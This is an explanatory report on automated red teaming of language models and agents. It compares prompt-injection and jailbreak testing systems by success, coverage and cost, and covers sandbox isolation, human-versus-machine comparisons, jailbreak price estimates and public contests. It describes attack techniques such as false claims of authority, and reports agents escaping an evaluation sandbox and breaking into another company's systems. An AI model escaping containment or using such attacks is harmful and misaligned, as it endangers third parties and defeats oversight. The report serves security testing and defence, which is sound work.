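OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It calls for reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and cooperation with the system's defenders. ASPIRE automates much of the work in the middle phases. People still have to decide at the start what the organisation needs to protect, and they have to repair the weaknesses at the end.

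Automated tests can be hard to reproduce because an attacker model can write different text each time. The store should therefore hold the exact text of each attack, the versions and settings of every model involved, and the full record of the run. Another person can then replay the attack several times and report how often it works.

NIST's terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, helps testers state what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It is less useful as a test procedure. Derczynski and colleagues considered its 2024 edition better suited to analysing risks than to auditing a model. The agent-hijacking evaluations by CAISI, part of NIST, offer more practical lessons, chiefly that testers should develop new attacks for each target and make repeated attempts.

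### Why the tests need isolation

A successful test makes the target do something harmful, so tests should run where the action has no real consequences. In one of ASPIRE's tests, the agent gave an outsider lasting access to simulated private code repositories. On a real account, this would have been a security breach. Wang and colleagues likewise ran PIMiner's attacks only in sandboxes, which are closed environments without real users or private data.

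Isolation also keeps the results accurate. Some of ASPIRE's tests check for lasting changes, such as a false entry in the agent's memory. If the tester doesn't restore the environment afterwards, that entry could cause a failure in the next test, and the tester would attribute the failure to the wrong attack.

Both the testing system and the target can be dangerous. AutoRedTeamer writes and runs new attack code, and a capable target may try to escape its environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into another company's systems, as the independent evaluator METR described in an investigation that August. Testers should assume that the target may attack the sandbox, and limit its access to networks, passwords and the grading code.

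These limits partly conflict with OWASP's advice to test a system in its production configuration. A practical compromise is to test a full copy of the product, with the same model, filters and permissions, but with invented accounts and no connection to external systems. Derczynski and colleagues advise testers who have to use the live product to get authorisation first, because a scan can affect a working system. The logs also need protection, because a real attacker could use the successful attacks recorded in them until the developers fix the weaknesses.

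## How the testing systems are themselves evaluated

The developers of a testing system usually report how often it breaks its targets. That figure doesn't show whether the system found many weaknesses or the same one repeatedly, or how much the search cost. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, therefore judge such systems by three measures:

- Success is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works within a stated number of attempts (ASR@k).
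- Coverage is the share of known attack techniques with which the system has succeeded at least once.
- Cost is the number of attempts, and the time, computing or money they take.

### Why success and coverage can disagree

Suppose system A breaks 60 of 100 scenarios using only 2 of 34 known techniques, while system B breaks 45 using 20 techniques. A has a higher success rate (60% versus 45%), but B has higher coverage of the known techniques (about 59% versus about 6%).

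The developer then trains the target to resist A's two techniques, and the training does not affect any others. A's success rate could fall to zero even though at least 18 of B's techniques still work. A developer who saw only A's results would think the target was secure.

Coverage counts a technique once, no matter how often it works. B might have broken 26 scenarios with one technique and one scenario with each of the other 19. Testers should therefore also report how many scenarios each technique broke.

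An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that leaves out the most effective technique overstates the target's security. Even an adaptive search may not use every technique fully. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario, but withstood an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%.

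Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate than by the number of distinct weaknesses they remove. In the tests of ASPIRE, the framework that plans its own tests, the PIGuard detector lowered the success rate more than MELON or spotlighting did, but MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct weaknesses and PIGuard only 12.5%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

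### From Rainbow Teaming's grid to AutoPI

Neuron coverage, the older measure for image classifiers, counted the neurons that tests activated. For language models, researchers began to count kinds of attack instead. Rainbow Teaming, a jailbreak generator that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. It searches for an attack to fill every cell, so more attacks in a filled cell don't increase its coverage.

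The number of filled cells combines variety in what the attacker asks for with variety in how the attacker asks. In a grid of ten risks and ten styles, one style that works for every risk fills ten cells. Ten styles that each work for a single risk also fill ten cells, but they reveal many more ways to attack the target.

AutoPI, published in November 2026, classifies injections only by how they are built, so an injection's technique stays the same whether the attacker wants a payment or a password. It uses PIAtlas, a taxonomy by the same two researchers, which divides injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One class covers social pressure, such as false claims of authority, and another covers ways of disguising the text.

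AutoPI also uses the taxonomy to guide its search. For each scenario, its coverage strategy works as follows:

1. It tries AgentDojo's prepared injection.
2. A language model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, working from the taxonomy's definitions.
3. If these fail, a second role of the same model reads the records and diagnoses each failure. The first role then writes up to three new versions of each injection, keeping to its sub-technique.

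This gives at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. To save money, the search stops at the first success in each scenario. A second strategy skips the taxonomy and rewrites the prepared injection up to 600 times. The attacker in both strategies knows the user's request, which few real attackers would.

### The equal-cost comparison

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other systems: PIMiner, which keeps a library of strategies; the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which learned through reinforcement learning; and AutoDojo. They tested the attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI also used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks.

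The researchers gave each system the same amount of computing that AutoPI's coverage strategy had used, about 51 GPU-hours. This amount allowed about 32 attempts per scenario for PIMiner and 41 for *Climbing the Hill*, compared with up to 529 for AutoPI. Giving each system the same number of attempts would have been unfair, because one PIMiner attempt took about 24 times as much computing as one AutoPI attempt.

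| Testing system | Success, all four workplaces | Success without the office suite | Techniques covered, of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, coverage strategy | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, rewriting strategy | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | not run | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |

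*Climbing the Hill* had the highest success rate, and AutoPI's coverage strategy had the highest coverage. Coverage was measured in a separate test, in which PIMiner, *Climbing the Hill* and AutoDojo each had more than their equal-cost share of attempts, so the tight budget does not explain their lower coverage. AutoDojo's success rate is an upper bound because it used about three times its share.

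No single AutoPI strategy did well on both measures. With 529 attempts each, the rewriting strategy broke 67.0% of scenarios and the coverage strategy broke 42.9%. The prepared injection was a good starting point, and 99% of the rewriting strategy's successes still used one of that injection's techniques. Similarly, more than 99% of the successful attacks in *Climbing the Hill* included a claim of authority.

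PIMiner, *Climbing the Hill* and AutoDojo together covered 28 of the 34 techniques, and AutoPI's coverage strategy added the other six. Every technique therefore worked at least once on this target, although no single system covered them all.

#### How to count the cost of training

The cost of an attacker that needs training depends on how much its owner uses it afterwards. Damianakis and Psounis estimated that training the *Climbing the Hill* attacker would take about 78 GPU-hours on their equipment, more than the whole budget for the comparison. They spread this over the 99,000 attempts it made in their experiments:

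78 × 3,600 / 99,000 ≈ 2.8 GPU-seconds per attempt.

Running the attacker took another 1.8. A company that made ten times as many attempts would use only about 0.3 GPU-seconds of training per attempt. The estimate is also a lower bound, because the original attacker trained against paid commercial models, and its developers did not report the cost.

A testing method that uses less compute per attempt may still need more for each success. With the same total compute, *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's coverage strategy, even though each of its attempts used far more.

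### Checks against circular scoring

AutoPI writes its attacks from the taxonomy that determines its coverage score, and the same researchers created the system and the taxonomy, so a high score might only show that the system had followed its own taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis made three checks.

First, they labelled every system's successful attacks in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack in three separate calls, given only the attack text and not the name of the system that wrote it. A technique counted if at least two of the calls identified it, so AutoPI got no credit for a planned technique that did not appear in the text. The labels were less complete for AutoPI's rivals because the labelling model's safety filter blocked some calls. This removed about 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke and 5% of those that *Climbing the Hill* broke, but at most three of AutoPI's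 in any run.

Second, they compared equal numbers of successes, since a system with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's coverage strategy averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to two or three. The lead was larger on scenarios that the prepared injection had not broken, where AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

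For the third check, which did not use the taxonomy, the researchers used an embedding model to turn each attack into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the lists were. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were about as far apart as AutoPI's with one embedding model and farther apart with another. On the scenarios that the prepared injection had not broken, AutoPI's attacks were farther apart with both.

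These checks support AutoPI's lead, but its advantage over PIMiner is modest and depends on the sample. AutoPI had no advantage on the 41 scenarios from the 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection. In samples of eight successful attacks on those scenarios, PIMiner used an average of 16.9 different techniques and AutoPI 8.8, partly because each PIMiner attack combined about five techniques and each AutoPI attack used fewer than two.

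AutoPI's wider coverage may make its attacks better training data, but the researchers did not test this by training a defender on them. They cite another study in which adding attacks built on two templates to the training data made a model slightly worse at resisting an unfamiliar kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. PIPETTE's results also suggest that varied attacks make better training data.

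### The results on Claude Haiku 5.5

Damianakis and Psounis ran a smaller test of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, without holding the methods to equal cost. AutoPI's coverage strategy broke six scenarios, and PIMiner and *Climbing the Hill* broke five each. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo four.

The paper reports that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AutoPI also had up to 529 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 for *Climbing the Hill*, 50 to 200 for PIMiner and 30 for AutoDojo. The prepared injection succeeded in four scenarios on its own.

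AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes. *Climbing the Hill* covered four, PIMiner two and AutoDojo one. Each system had only four to six successes, so one more could change these figures considerably. The test is better evidence of Haiku's resistance than of which testing system is best.

### Comparing machines with people

In early comparisons, people were more successful than automated systems at attacking chatbots. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues had people attack defended chatbots over several messages. The human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences with reported success rates below 10% for automated attacks. The automated attacks used only one message, and the researchers' main criticism was that such tests are not a realistic threat model. The difference therefore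 reflects both human skill and longer conversations, which automated attackers can now hold too.

In 2025, two studies used puzzles from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared users who wrote their attacks by hand with users who automated at least some of the work:

| How the user worked | Success rate |
|---|---|
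| By hand | 47.6% |
| Partly automated | 63.1% |
| Fully automated | 76.9% |

Each result covers one user's work on one puzzle, not a single message, so the rates don't show which method needed fewer attempts. The automated groups were also small, with 347 user-puzzle pairs. People who used automation did better, but they were only 3% to 5% of users and may have been better attackers to begin with, so the study doesn't show how much an average user would gain from it.

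AIRTBench, also from 2025, tested language models on 70 Crucible puzzles, in which they wrote and ran code to attack black-box targets. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles (61%) at least once, but only about 47% of its runs succeeded. AIRTBench reports that models often solved in minutes puzzles that took people hours or days. The models did much better at prompt injection than at breaking into the surrounding system or recovering a model's private data. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

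#### GPT-Red's 84% against 13%

GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder. The scenarios came from the 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection, and the target was GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones.

GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. During training it sometimes saw the target's full response and often the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. Contestants could also make repeated attempts, but the contest's published rates count each attempt separately. If the 13% was calculated the same way, the comparison is between the average human attempt and the result of GPT-Red's whole search.

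This can make a large difference. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 13 attempts would be

1 − 0.87^13 ≈ 84%.

This shows how much of such a gap could come from the way attempts are counted. It doesn't show that 13 human attempts would match GPT-Red, because real attempts are not independent.

OpenAI's other results show that access to the target and training as an attacker both helped. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

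Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not cover. The comparison could not test this because, according to OpenAI's web post, both people and GPT-Red worked on pre-specified environments.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses an average person, the best person or a whole group. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the contestants as a group beat the automated search, but the search beat two of the three people who attempted every case. Individual results are more relevant to a company that wants to replace one hired tester, while the group's result is more relevant to a company worried about thousands of outsiders attacking its product.

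### When success rates can be compared

A difference between two success rates says something about the testing systems only if the other conditions match:

- The scenarios are the same, and so are the target's version, settings and filters.
- The attackers have the same knowledge of the user's request and the same access to the target's responses.
- The budgets are equal in attempts or in cost, depending on the question, and trial runs count towards them.
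- The same grader applies the same definition of success.
- The rates have the same unit, such as one attempt, one scenario or one group of people.

In AutoPI's experiments, the ranking of attack methods changed with the budget. On the first attempt, *Climbing the Hill* broke 42.6% of scenarios, PIMiner 31.9% and AutoPI 10.4%, but at equal cost AutoPI's rewriting strategy had overtaken PIMiner. Testers should therefore publish success rates at several budgets, because results for only one would hide such changes.

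The choice of scenarios mattered even more for *Climbing the Hill*. Its success rate was 84.1% across all four workplaces and 96.9% without the office suite, the hardest of the four. AutoDojo's 62.2% is not comparable with the 84.1%, because AutoDojo did not run in the office suite.

Some scenarios may be impossible to break because the target can't perform the attacker's task even when its user asks for it directly. The highest possible attack success rate is then below 100%, and it differs between targets. Damianakis and Psounis estimated this limit by giving Qwen each of the attacker's tasks 50 times as an ordinary request.

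Systems tested under the same conditions can still differ in preparation. PIMiner had built its library on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen as the target, and had also seen 20 of the 41 contest scenarios. Across all 41 scenarios, PIMiner broke 16 and AutoPI's coverage strategy broke 14. On the 21 that PIMiner had not seen, AutoPI broke 10 and PIMiner broke 9. Both gaps are too small to show which system is better.

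Success rates from separate papers seldom meet these conditions. The safest way to compare two systems is to rerun the older one alongside the new one, as AutoPI's developers did. If that is impossible, a reader can check whether the papers' rankings agree, but the difference between their success rates is rarely meaningful.

### The cost of breaking a safeguard

The cost of breaking a target can also measure its security. If the same testing system is used on every target, those that cost more to break are better defended against it. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, used this measure in its AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026, which tests whether jailbreaks can get AI systems to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

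Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 more chosen by an experienced red teamer. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

#### How the estimate works

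The technical report's detailed estimate imagines an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and tries not to waste money. The attacker takes random combinations one at a time and tests each on eight requests. If it works on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that it is reliable. The estimated cost is

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor.

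Suppose a query costs one cent, 5% of combinations pass the first test and 1 in 200 is universal. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 queries per combination and tries 200 combinations, which costs $25.50.

The duplication factor adjusts the estimate for near copies. Ten successful combinations that all rely on the same trick are one weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. If the factor is 2, the estimate rises to $51.

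These are the published estimates for each area:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

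The entries over $14,200 are statistical lower limits for cases where the random search found no universal jailbreak. They don't show that the four models are equally secure in biology, or that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure overall.

The 500 combinations the red teamer chose included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while random search found 63 and 18, respectively. Neither method found any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

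#### What the prices mean

The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, compared with $206 in the table. The technical report also describes a simpler measure that divides the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. This measure counts near copies in full and leaves out the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

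Skipping the initial eight-request test raised the median cost of breaking Grok across the five areas from $164 to $925. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, with Grok the cheapest to break and Gemini next, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

The grader's errors probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are. In a sample with human labels, the grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of other answers as successful. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

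The announcement says the figures describe an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. This omission matters most for the strongest models, because the UK's AI Security Institute, with inside help, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. A price above $14,200 therefore applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did.

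### Why public contests continue

Contests that pay people to attack models are getting larger, even if GPT-Red can beat the average contestant. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection attacks. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

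Contests supply attacks and test scenarios that automated systems need. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, cites 19 public competitions as the source of its attacks. AutoPI and GPT-Red were both tested on contest scenarios written by people other than their developers. Such scenarios are a useful check when a system's other good results come from tasks its own developers chose.

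A large group also makes far more attempts than most researchers can. In the contest of March and April 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts and broke the 22 models 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The success rate was only about 3.4%, but the contest still produced a large collection of working attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls contests a "unique way" to assess security under pressure from attackers.

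People without technical training can be good at jailbreaking AI systems. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the platform opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day, according to Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive.

Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The platform's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep them interested. The new platform therefore has practice challenges for beginners and training certificates. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in contests, but a smaller pool of skilled people would make their results harder to interpret. If fewer attacks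 succeed next year, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stopped taking part.
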